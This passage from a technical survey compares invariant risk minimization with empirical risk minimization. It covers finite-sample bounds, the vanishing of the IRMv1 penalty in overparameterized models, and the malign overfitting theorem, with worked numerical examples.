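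Suppose instead that the same scan indicates disease with probability 0.9 in one hospital and 0.3 in another, and both hospitals are equally common. The pooled probability is 0.6, so a classifier that uses only the scan predicts disease and is wrong 40% of the time on average. Adding the hospital as an input reduces the error rate to 20%.

IRM would not close this gap, because its predictor also uses only the input. When test environments come from the same mix as the training environments, $R^*_{\text{pool}}$ is the lowest average error either method can reach. ERM reaches it with unlimited data and a rich enough model.

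### The regimes compared

The table returns to performance in the worst test environment. "Same" means that ERM and IRM have the same set of solutions.

| Solutions | Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Right | Covariate shift, a model class that contains $m$, and test inputs that all occur in training |
| Same | Right | Linear regression with fully informative features and training inputs that vary in every direction |
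| Same | Right | Separable linear classification with fully informative features, where every test combination occurs in training |
| Same | Can be wrong | Separable linear classification with fully informative features, where the spurious features take new values |
| Same | Can be wrong, with no guarantee for any method | Separable linear classification with fully informative features, where the invariant features take new values |
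| Sometimes the same | Can be wrong | Partially informative features and too few environments |
| Different | IRM right, ERM wrong | Linear regression with partially informative features and enough varied environments |
| Can differ | Either may be better | Covariate shift with a model class that does not contain $m$ |

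## Theory with limited data: how many samples each method needs

The results so far assumed that the learner has exact risks and gradients. With a finite sample it has to estimate them, and IRM has more to estimate than ERM because its penalty depends on gradients as well as losses. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja et al., 2020; corrected 2022) derives a sample complexity for each method, meaning a number of examples that is enough to bring the learner within a stated error with a stated probability. Under covariate shift, where the two methods share a solution when data are unlimited, the sample complexities are nearly equal in some settings and far apart in others. Under confounding or anti-causal dependence, IRM has the larger sample complexity, but ERM approaches the wrong predictor however much data it has.

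### Empirical IRM

Since even the right predictor fails a strict invariance test in a finite sample, Ahuja and colleagues allow some slack $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\Phi \in \mathcal{H}} \hat R(\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R'(\Phi) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available predictors, $\hat R$ is the average loss on the pooled sample, and $\hat R'$ is an estimate of the penalty

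$$R'(\Phi) = \sum_{e} \pi^e \left(\nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right)^2$$

where $\pi^e$ is the share of the data that comes from environment $e$. They call this method empirical IRM. It is IRMv1 with a limit on the penalty instead of a penalty weight, so a small $\epsilon$ plays the same role as a large $\lambda$.

As with the small batches in IRMv1, squaring a noisy gradient overstates the penalty on average. To see by how much, let $g$ be the derivative of the loss on a single example when we multiply the prediction by $w$, evaluated at $w=1$. The penalty in one environment is $(\mathbb{E}[g])^2$, but with $n$ examples the squared sample average of $g$ has the expected value

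$$(\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{n}$$

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the invariant predictor has $\mathbb{E}[g]=0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(g)=0.1875$. With 100 examples per environment, its estimated penalty therefore averages 0.0019, slightly more than the ERM predictor's true penalty of 0.0018.

To remove this bias, Ahuja and colleagues apply the original implementation's two-batch method to single examples. They split the examples in each environment into pairs and multiply the two derivatives in each pair. The examples are independent, so the expected value of the product is exactly $(\mathbb{E}[g])^2$. The estimate is then an average of independent, bounded terms, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far it is likely to stray from its expected value.

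Pairing makes the estimate unbiased, but the estimate is noisy because each example appears in only one product. In the two-bit example, with 100 examples in each of two environments, the standard deviation of the estimated penalty is 0.019. That is about ten times the difference in penalty between the ERM and invariant predictors.

### The general bound and the boundary gap

Suppose first that we know nothing about the kind of shift. Empirical IRM chooses the lowest-risk predictor among those that pass the invariance test on the sample, while the ideal version chooses among those that pass on the true distributions. If these two sets differ by even one predictor, the solutions can be very different. For example, a predictor that relies on colour may have a true penalty just above $\epsilon$ and a much lower training risk than any predictor that truly passes. If sampling error brings its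 measured penalty below $\epsilon$, empirical IRM will choose it. Sampling error can also exclude the predictor that the ideal version would choose.

The proof therefore requires the sample to recover the set of passing predictors exactly. How hard this is depends on the boundary gap

$$\kappa = \min_{\Phi \in \mathcal{H}} |R'(\Phi) - \epsilon|$$

which is the distance from the threshold to the nearest penalty. If every estimated penalty is within $\kappa/2$ of its true value, no predictor ends up on the wrong side. Let $L$ be a bound on the size of the loss, $L'$ a bound on the size of $g$, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure. For a finite set $\mathcal{H}$, the risk of empirical IRM is within $\nu$ of the ideal version's risk, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the total number of examples exceeds

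$$\max\left\{\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\right\}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

The corresponding textbook bound for ERM has no gap in it:

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

If $\mathcal{H}$ contains an invariant predictor, $\kappa$ is at most $\epsilon$, since that predictor has zero penalty, and $\kappa$ is usually much smaller. If a million predictors had penalties spread evenly between 0 and 1, one penalty would be within a millionth of the threshold, and the bound would exceed 290 trillion examples for $L'=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. In a continuous class such as a neural network, some predictor's penalty may equal the threshold exactly, which makes $\kappa$ zero. For such classes, Ahuja and colleagues instead let the learner's slack slightly exceed the original, and assume that a small increase admits only predictors close to those that already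 passed.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the gap no longer matters, because the best predictor, $m$, again has both the lowest risk and zero penalty. If $m$ passes the test on the sample, empirical IRM chooses a predictor whose empirical risk is no higher than that of $m$, whichever other predictors pass. If the sample also estimates all the risks accurately, the chosen predictor's true risk is close to that of $m$.

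The resulting bound for empirical IRM is

$$\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

The first term is almost the same as ERM's bound. The second term does not contain $|\mathcal{H}|$, because only one predictor has to pass.

The table shows what the bounds require for a million predictors with $L=L'=1$, $\nu=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. It includes the bound for confounding and anti-causal dependence, which the next subsection explains.

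| Method and setting | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, either setting | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| IRM, covariate shift | 14,560 | 590,000 |
| IRM, confounding or anti-causal dependence | 28,000 | 2,800,000 |

At $\epsilon=0.1$, the small difference between the methods under covariate shift arises only because the proof for IRM has to rule out two kinds of failure instead of one. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that for large classes of predictors there is no clear winner. But with a million predictors, the second term overtakes the first once $\epsilon$ falls below about 0.06, and at $\epsilon=0.01$ IRM's bound is 42 times ERM's. (Their appendix derives $\log(4/\delta)$ where the stated result has $\log(2/\delta)$, which would raise the figure from 590,000 to about 701,000.)

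Their conclusion does hold if the class is large enough. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the class must contain more than $10^{318}$ predictors. A model with 34 parameters, each a 32-bit number, can represent enough predictors to meet this condition. However, for a network with a million parameters, the bounds are about 18 billion examples for both methods, so the theory does not explain how either method behaves on ordinary datasets.

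Most of the jump to 590,000 also comes from the paired estimator. Suppose we use the squared sample average instead, with two equally large environments. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,015 examples per environment are enough for the average of $g$ at $m$ to be within 0.1 of zero in both environments, with probability 97.5%. The estimated penalty of $m$ is then below 0.01, so $m$ passes with about 2,030 examples in total. This calculation already includes the upward bias. IRM's bound at $\epsilon=0.01$ is then 14,560 again, and "no clear winner" is still a fair description until the slack is much smaller.

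For both methods, the bounds control the average risk on the training environments, not the risk in a new one. If the loss can be as large as 1 and $\nu=0.1$, a predictor may be completely wrong on a tenth of the training inputs, and a new environment might contain only inputs of that kind. Ahuja and colleagues deal with this by assuming that $\nu$ is smaller than the difference between the risks of any two predictors, so that both methods must return $m$. Among a million predictors with risks between 0 and 1, at least two must have risks within about a millionth of each other, so meeting this assumption would take roughly 140 trillion examples. It would be enough for $\nu$ to be smaller than the gap between the risk of $m$ and the other risks, but nothing guarantees that this gap is large.

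### Confounding and anti-causal dependence

For the other two kinds of shift, Ahuja and colleagues used the linear model from the original IRM theorem. Let $\eta$ be the noise in the label and $v^*$ the weights of the optimal invariant predictor. Empirical IRM with slack $\epsilon/2$ finds weights $\hat v$ that satisfy $\lVert\hat v - v^*\rVert^2 \le \epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples exceeds

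$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

The class-size term $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ now multiplies $1/\epsilon^2$, because every predictor far from $v^*$ has to fail the test, whereas under covariate shift only one predictor had to pass. When the slack is small, a complex model class therefore increases the number of samples needed more than it did under covariate shift. For linear models with continuous weights, a term that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs replaces $\log|\mathcal{H}|$.

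The risk tolerance $\nu$ does not appear in this bound because the assumptions ensure that every predictor that passes the test is close to $v^*$, even if it does not have the lowest risk. In particular, the theorem assumes that all the weight vectors in $\mathcal{H}$ are longer than some minimum length. This excludes the predictor that always outputs zero, which passes any invariance test.

In the numerical example, the weights are within 0.32 of $v^*$ with 28,000 examples and within 0.1 with 2.8 million. Reducing the distance by a factor of ten would take 10,000 times as many examples.

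ERM needs only 14,000 examples to come close to its own optimum, but that optimum is the wrong predictor. At $v^*$, the gradient of the pooled risk is proportional to

$$\sum_e \pi^e c^e, \qquad c^e = \mathbb{E}[X^e \eta^e]$$

so ERM converges to $v^*$ only if the covariances between the inputs and the noise cancel across environments. Suppose there is one spurious feature, whose covariance with the noise is 0.3 in one environment and −0.1 in another. These cancel if exactly a quarter of the data comes from the first environment. Any other mixture leaves ERM with a lasting bias, although the bias may be small.

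### The erratum and the diversity assumption

Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai pointed out an error in the original proof of the bound for confounding and anti-causal dependence. Ahuja and colleagues repaired the proof in the 2022 version and reported that their main findings had not changed.

The repaired theorem depends on a more demanding version of linear general position, the original theorem's condition on how much the environments differ. Let $\Sigma^e = \mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]$. For every vector $x$ with squared length at least $\epsilon$, the vectors $\Sigma^e x - c^e$ from the different environments must spread out in all directions by at least a fixed amount. (Formally, if these vectors are the columns of a matrix $Q(x)$, the smallest eigenvalue of $Q(x)Q(x)^\top$ must exceed a constant.)

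For any fixed set of environments, this assumption fails once $\epsilon$ is small enough. The noise is uncorrelated with the invariant features, so $c^e$ has no component in the direction of $v^*$. When $x$ is short, $\Sigma^e x$ is short too. The spread in the direction of $v^*$ therefore shrinks at least in proportion to $\epsilon$ and eventually falls below the required constant. So the theorem does not imply that IRM's error goes to zero as data accumulate from the same environments. A similar result probably holds when the environments are diverse, since the penalty is then roughly quadratic near $v^*$, but the constant could be large.

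The slack can cause much larger errors when the environments are not diverse. In the earlier regression example with noise variances of 10 and 20, IRM with exact invariance finds the correct predictor, $X_1$. With a slack of $\epsilon = 0.01$, it chooses roughly $0.80X_1 + 0.40X_2$, even with squared-error loss and unlimited data from both environments in equal amounts. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the weight on $X_2$ is still about 0.13. This weight falls only as the fourth root of $\epsilon$, so reducing it tenfold requires a slack 10,000 times smaller, and a sample bound proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ would then grow by a factor of 100 million.

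### How many environments the bounds assume

A large sample cannot make up for a lack of environments. The matrix $Q(x)$ has one column per environment, so the diversity assumption requires at least as many environments as inputs. The theorem would give no guarantee for a study that used more than five inputs and drew its patients from five hospitals, even if it had millions of patients.

Ahuja and colleagues extended the result to labels that are polynomial functions of the invariant features by treating every product of up to $p$ inputs as a separate input. With $n$ original inputs there are $n + n^2 + \dots + n^p$ such products, so the number of environments has to grow in proportion to $n^p$. Ten inputs give 110 products at degree 2 and 1,110 at degree 3. These counts include duplicates such as $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$, which must be removed because they are identical in every environment.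 That leaves 65 products at degree 2 and 285 at degree 3.

Their simulated regressions show what happens with too few environments, using ten inputs and two training environments. The table gives the squared distance between the estimated weights and those of the optimal invariant predictor, averaged over 25 trials, so lower is better.

| Kind of shift | ERM, 50 examples | IRM, 50 examples | ERM, 2,000 examples | IRM, 2,000 examples |
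|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Confounding | 1.48 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Anti-causal dependence | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Confounding and anti-causal dependence | 1.81 | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Under covariate shift, both methods approach the right answer, and ERM's error is about half of IRM's at 2,000 examples. Under anti-causal dependence, ERM's error levels off, as the theory predicts. But IRM's error also levels off, at 0.53 with 1,000 examples and 0.54 with 2,000. One would expect this with two environments and ten inputs, though the choice of penalty weight may also have contributed. The experimenters tried no weight above 0.1 and chose among them by performance on held-out data from the training environments, which favours predictors that use the spurious features.

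In the confounded case, ERM's lasting bias happened to be very small, so IRM's advantage disappeared as the sample grew. IRM's advantage at 50 examples may be partly because the experimenters solved ERM exactly but trained IRM by gradient descent, which can act as regularisation when data are scarce. Experiments on variants of Colored MNIST, covered in a later section, show the effect of sample size more clearly.

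### Why comparing the bounds does not settle the matter

All these figures are upper bounds, so 14,000 examples for ERM and 28,000 for IRM are enough, given the assumptions. The true requirements might be much smaller and in either order, such as 5,000 for ERM and 500 for IRM. Proving that ERM needs less data than IRM would require a lower bound for IRM, meaning a sample size below which IRM fails on some problem. Ahuja and colleagues did not derive one. As the change of estimator showed, a different proof can reduce an upper bound by a factor of 40 for the same problem.

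They did establish that the methods converge to different solutions under confounding or anti-causal dependence, where ERM is biased for almost every mixture of the environments. This result doesn't depend on how tight the sample bounds are.

### Later theory: representations and observed features

Most later finite-sample theory studies a simpler problem than the one IRM addresses. In this simpler problem, the inputs are already meaningful variables, such as age and blood pressure, and the learner only has to select the right subset. IRM also has to construct its features from raw inputs such as pixels.

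Parulekar and Shakkottai, who had found the error in the earlier proof, studied a problem closer to IRM. Their paper with Karthikeyan Shanmugam, *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022), shows that in linear causal models, a representation that is approximately invariant across a large enough sample of training environments will remain so in most other environments from the same family. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The number of training environments required need not grow with the total number of variables when the environments intervene on only a few variables, each with few direct causes. This is more encouraging than a result that requires an environment for every input. However, the guarantee covers most environments from a family, not the worst one, and invariance does not by itself ensure a lower error than ERM's.

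*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) studies how to select among observed features in linear regression. Its objective adds a penalty to the pooled squared error. For each selected feature and each environment, the penalty measures any remaining correlation between the prediction errors and that feature. This is stricter than scalar IRM, which checks only one weighted sum of these correlations. The paper proves finite-sample error bounds for the estimator, including for problems with spurious features.

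The difficulty is computational, because the method has to search over subsets of features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and forty have about a trillion. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with a linear model and two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial invariant predictor exists. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve this problem efficiently in general. So a sample may contain enough information to identify the right features even though no fast algorithm can reliably find them. Extra assumptions can make the problem easier, and the paper also proposes an efficient method for such cases.

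Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, analysed invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of features to see whether the label's distribution given those features is the same in all environments. If the environments are diverse enough, a subset passes exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects, so the smallest passing subset is the set of direct causes.

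With finite data, this also requires every non-invariant subset to violate invariance by a margin larger than the estimation error, much as the general bound for IRM required that no penalty lie too close to $\epsilon$. The total number of features has little effect because it enters only through a logarithm in a preliminary screening step. Estimating the conditional distributions needs the most data. The error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest environment, so adding data to the largest hospital does not help. Halving the margin requires four times as much data at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, and sixteen times as much at the slower rate $n^{-1/4}$.

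The tests can also be unreliable. Patel found that two natural designs wrongly rejected invariant subsets 49.3% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. The design Patel chose still rejected them too often.

### When some data from the new environment are available

IRM assumes the learner has no data from the test environment. In practice, a hospital that wants to use a model may have unlabelled scans or a few dozen labelled ones. Two recent papers show what such data can add, both again for observed features.

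*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) uses unlabelled data to handle cases where the relation between features and label changes. Suppose a blood marker averages 3 in patients with a disease and 1 in patients without it, in every hospital. If the marker averages 2.4 among a new hospital's patients, 70% of them have the disease, because $3\times0.7 + 1\times0.3 = 2.4$. The method applies this calculation separately to patients with different values of the other features. It needs much more data when the two averages are close. With averages of 3 and 1, an error of 0.05 in the hospital's average changes the estimate by only 2.5 percentage points, but with averages of 1.1 and 1, the same error would change it by 50 points. The paper's finite-sample guarantee therefore depends on estimation error as well as on departures from the assumed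 invariance.

With labelled data from the new environment, called the target, a learner can take the more direct approach of testing several candidate predictors there. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for linear regression. Each candidate uses a different subset of features and learns its weights from plentiful data in the training environments. The learner also has $n_Q$ labelled examples from the target.

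The procedure splits the target examples into two halves. It fits an ordinary regression to the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's. If none survive, it returns the ordinary regression, so poor candidates cannot do much harm. Otherwise, it uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a single predictor, then discards those too far from the combination. It repeats the combining and discarding until nothing changes.

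Whether the procedure finds a good candidate depends on the risk margins, meaning how much higher the target risk of each other candidate is than that of the best one. If $M$ candidates survive the first step, margins above about

$$\frac{\log M}{n_Q}$$

are enough, provided that the best candidate is itself accurate and the distribution of the inputs has not changed too much. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest average loss on the target sample has a weaker guarantee, with an error of order $\sqrt{\log M/n_Q}$. Setting the unknown constants to 1, a margin of 0.05 among 64 candidates takes about 83 target examples with the procedure and about 1,660 with the simple comparison.

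The procedure can also need far fewer target examples than a method that uses target data alone. Ordinary regression on $d$ features needs about $d/0.01$ target examples to come within 0.01 of the lowest possible risk, or 1,000 for ten features. When the margins are wide and one candidate is very accurate, the number of examples the procedure needs depends on $d$ but not on the desired accuracy.

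Kostin and colleagues also proved a lower bound. With two candidates and a margin of $\Delta$, any algorithm with fewer than about $1/\Delta$ target examples will, on some problems, have an excess risk of order $\Delta$ with at least a fixed probability, even if it has unlimited data from the training environments. They left open whether the factor $\log M$ is necessary when there are many candidates. A narrow margin does limited harm in practice, though, because two candidates that are hard to tell apart also have similar risks.

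In a small example that connects this to IRM, features $X_1$ and $X_2$ cause the label, $X_3$ and $X_4$ are its effects, and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the target, the means of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the offset of $X_3$ relative to the label all rise by $t$. The relation between $X_4$ and the label does not change.

| Features used | Target risk | At $t=1$ | At $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
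| $X_1, X_2$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_4$ | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Suppose the two training environments differ only in the mean of $X_1$. The label then has the same relation to the full set of four features in both environments, so IRM and ERM both use all four. Using all four is the best choice at $t=1$ but a poor one at $t=3$, and we could not tell which case applies from any amount of data from these two environments.

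A few target examples can show whether using all four features is best. The margin between the last two rows is 0.06 after the small shift ($t=1$) and 0.83 after the large one ($t=3$). With the constants again set to 1, it takes about 18 examples to recognise that all four features are best after the small shift, and only one or two to recognise that they are not best after the large shift. In simulations with eight candidate subsets, four target examples were too few for shifts of intermediate size, but eight examples gave a clearly lower risk.

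Invariance across the training environments can help by shortening the list of candidate feature subsets, but it doesn't always do so. In an experiment on gene-expression data, Kostin and colleagues found that no subset passed the invariance test, probably because unmeasured variables influenced many of the genes. They therefore had to use all 512 possible subsets as candidates.

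## Overfitting: why the invariance penalty stops working in large models

The sample bounds in the previous section allowed some slack in the invariance test and assumed a limited class of predictors. Without the slack, sampling noise can make IRM reject every useful predictor. The limit on the class probably matters more in practice, because modern networks are usually large enough to fit every training example, and the IRMv1 penalty is then close to zero whatever features the network uses.

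### Sampling noise and the penalty weight

Kamath and colleagues illustrated the first problem with three two-bit environments. The digit bit is wrong 25% of the time in all three, and the colour bit is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact rates, full and scalar IRM both find the digit-only predictor, which outputs 0.5 or −0.5. To imitate a finite sample, Kamath and colleagues then changed the rates slightly:

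| Digit error rate | Colour error rate | Best multiple of the digit bit | Gradient at the multiple 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.245 | 0.105 | 0.510 | −0.005 |
| 0.255 | 0.195 | 0.490 | +0.005 |
| 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.498 | +0.001 |

Errors of this size are normal. With 7,500 examples, the standard error of a 25% rate is half a percentage point.

No single multiple of the digit bit is now best in all three environments. Giving the colour bit some weight does not help, because the three conditions are all met only when all four predictions are zero. Exact scalar IRM therefore predicts zero for every input.

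IRMv1 is more tolerant of departures from invariance because it only penalises them. On the altered rates, the digit-only predictor has a total loss of 1.126 and a total penalty of 0.000051, while the zero predictor has a loss of 1.5 and no penalty. The zero predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,300. That is a little below the weights that Ahuja and colleagues tried on Colored MNIST, although the comparison is rough because the loss functions differ. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 behaves much the same on the exact and altered rates when $\lambda$ is small, but switches abruptly to the zero predictor on the altered rates as $\lambda$ grows.

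A small $\lambda$ has the opposite problem. With the exact rates, the ERM predictor has a better score than the digit-only one until $\lambda$ reaches about 41. So in this example there is a range of suitable weights, and its upper end depends on the amount of data. With $n$ examples per environment, sampling noise gives the digit-only predictor an average penalty of $0.1875/n$ in each environment, and its loss is 0.125 lower than that of the zero predictor. On average, the zero predictor wins when

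$$\lambda \cdot \frac{0.1875}{n} > 0.125, \qquad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 0.67\,n$$

With 100 examples per environment this limit is 67, which leaves almost no room above 41. With 10,000 examples it is 6,700.

$\lambda$ should therefore grow with the sample size, but not too fast. If $\lambda$ stays fixed as the data accumulate, IRMv1 converges to the solution for that $\lambda$, which still relies partly on colour. If $\lambda$ grows faster than $n$, the penalty from sampling noise eventually outweighs everything else. Here a weight proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ would avoid both problems. Kamath and colleagues suggested only that a suitable rate may exist, and they knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given dataset. They also proposed relaxing full IRM so that the classifier need only come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss in each environment, but left open how to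 do this in practice.

### The penalty when a model fits every example

A network trained on images can memorise individual examples, whereas a predictor in the two-bit model cannot because there are only four possible inputs. With squared loss, the gradient in IRMv1 is the average of $(f(x)-y)f(x)$ over the examples in an environment. If the network's output equals the label on every example, every term is zero, so the penalty is zero too.

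With logistic loss the penalty never reaches zero exactly, but it comes very close. Let $m = y f(x)$ be the margin of an example, which is positive when the prediction has the right sign. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and if every example in an environment has the same margin, the penalty is

$$\left(\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}\right)^2$$

| Margin of every example | Loss | Penalty | Penalty times 10,000 |
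|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.072 | 723 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

A network that already classifies every training example correctly can reduce the penalty just by making its outputs larger. Doubling the margins from 5 to 10 reduces the penalty more than 5,000-fold without changing the network's reliance on colour. Raising $\lambda$ strengthens the incentive to enlarge the outputs.

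*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that a model with zero training loss in every environment is a solution of full IRM and IRMv1, as well as of ERM, because no other final classifier can do better in any environment. The paper proves similar results for other invariance penalties, including V-REx.

Overfitting in a large model resembles covariate shift, where IRM has no advantage over ERM. In a finite set of photographs with no duplicates, each photograph has exactly one label. A model flexible enough to treat every photograph separately therefore fits all the environments with a single rule, even if the true distributions differ in how colour relates to the label.

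The penalty also weakens before the loss reaches zero. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the predictions are rescaled. With the loss $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$ and predictions of size 1, $L$ is 1, so a training loss of 0.001 limits the penalty to at most 0.002. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, that could still add 20 to the objective, so the bound does not show that the penalty becomes negligible at the weights people use.

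Lin and colleagues trained three-layer networks on Colored MNIST by ERM and measured the IRM penalty without applying it. They also recorded the share of test images whose predicted label changed with the colour. Both measures rose early in training as the networks learned to use colour. The penalty then fell towards zero as the networks memorised the data, but the share of colour-dependent predictions levelled off at 60% to 70%. The networks' hidden layers ranged from 64 to 1,024 units, and the penalty vanished sooner in wider networks. It also vanished sooner with 10,000 training images than with 20,000.

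This experiment shows that a low penalty is poor evidence of invariance in a large network. It does not by itself show that training with the penalty fails, since the penalty was large for part of the run and might have pushed the network away from colour then. But Lin and colleagues report that networks trained with IRM also ended training with a negligible penalty while still using spurious features, and that their performance fell quickly as the model grew or the data shrank.

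### The malign overfitting theorem

Some of the models that fit every training example use only invariant features, but Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that in some problems no training method can reliably find one. The title refers to "benign overfitting", the finding that large models often predict well on new data from the training distribution despite fitting the training data perfectly.

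Their model has two training environments and balanced labels $y=\pm1$. In an environment with parameter $\theta$, the input is

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\right)$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal and the orthogonal vector $\mu_s$ is the spurious one, with lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$. Only the parameter $\theta$, which lies between −1 and 1, differs between environments. Because there is only one spurious direction, two environments would be enough to identify it with unlimited data, so any failure here comes from finite data.

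A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. Its error rate in environment $\theta$ is

$$Q\left(\frac{w^\top\mu_c + \theta\, w^\top\mu_s}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The robust error is the highest such rate over all $\theta$ from −1 to 1. For example, if $w^\top\mu_c$ is 1 and $w^\top\mu_s$ is 2, in units of $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, the error rate is 0.1% at $\theta=1$ and 84% at $\theta=-1$, so the robust error is 84%. It reaches at least 50% whenever $w^\top\mu_s$ is as large as $w^\top\mu_c$.

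The theorem concerns interpolating classifiers, meaning those that fit every training example. To exclude models that treat each training point as a special case, it requires a minimum normalised margin $\gamma$:

$$\frac{y_i\, w^\top x_i}{\lVert w\rVert} > \gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d} \quad \text{for every training example } i$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$ is roughly the length of an input. Let the environments have $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, each more than 65, and let $N = N_1+N_2$. For any $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$ and any target error, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension $d > N$ for which the following three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%.

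1. *Invariance is attainable.* A two-stage algorithm, described below, has a robust error below the target.
2. *Interpolation is attainable.* The average of $y_i x_i$ over all the examples is a classifier that fits every example with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. *Interpolation precludes invariance.* If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any classifier that a method learns from the data and that fits every example with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 50%.

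The third statement applies to every learning method, including those that know which environment each example came from. An invariant classifier that fits all the data exists ($\mu_c$ is one), but the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit equally well.

### Why fitting every example brings in the spurious signal

The proof first shows that only combinations of the training inputs matter. The $N$ inputs span at most $N$ of the $d$ dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, the learner has no information about the directions of the two signals, so whatever part of $w$ lies there is almost at right angles to both when $d$ is large. One can therefore write

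$$w \approx \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i$$

Set $\sigma^2=1/d$, so that the noise in each input has length close to 1, and scale $w$ to length 1. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of the weights $\beta_i$ in the two environments. With $\theta=1$ in the first environment and $\theta_2$ in the second,

$$w^\top\mu_c \approx r_c^2\,(B_1+B_2), \qquad w^\top\mu_s \approx r_s^2\,(B_1+\theta_2 B_2)$$

To avoid using the spurious signal, a classifier needs $B_1+\theta_2B_2=0$, which is difficult when it also has to fit every example. In very high dimensions, the noise in one example is nearly orthogonal to the noise in every other, so the main way to fit example $i$ is to give it enough weight of its own. Each $\beta_i$ then has to be roughly $\gamma$ or more. Every example in the first environment therefore contributes some of the spurious signal, and $B_1$ has to be at least about $N_1\gamma$.

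If $\theta_2$ is negative, the second environment can cancel part of the spurious signal from the first. But because $w$ has length 1, the squares of the weights add up to about 1 at most, which limits $B_2$ to about $\sqrt{N_2}$. So a small second environment cannot cancel the signal from a large first one unless $\theta_2$ is strongly negative.

### The conditions on group size and signal strength

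The same argument gives the conditions of the theorem. The spurious signal dominates if

$$\theta_2 > -\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \ge C\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1\gamma}\right)$$

as long as both signals are weak compared with $1/\sqrt N$ and $d$ is large enough. The proof works with $C=32$. The table evaluates the conditions at the largest margin that the theorem allows, $\gamma = 1/(4\sqrt N)$.

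| Examples in the two environments | Values of $\theta_2$ covered | $r_s^2/r_c^2$ with $C=1$ | $r_s^2/r_c^2$ with $C=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 and 450 | above −0.01 | 6.7 | 213 |
| 800 and 100 | above −0.04 | 2.5 | 80 |
| 500,000 and 100 | all | 1.1 | 34 |

Interpolation is most harmful when one environment has much less data than the other, as when a study has many patients from one hospital and few from another. With balanced data, the theorem still applies if the spurious signal is almost absent from the second environment and much stronger than the invariant signal in the first. Smaller margins make both conditions stricter.

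Wald and colleagues conclude that the theorem "essentially precludes any interpolating learning rule from being consistently invariant". The word "consistently" matters because the theorem shows only that, for each pair of sample sizes, there is a problem on which interpolation fails. Interpolation may be harmless on other problems. The constants in the proof are also far from practical, requiring more than a trillion dimensions with 800 and 100 examples. Experiments are needed to show whether the effect appears at ordinary sizes.

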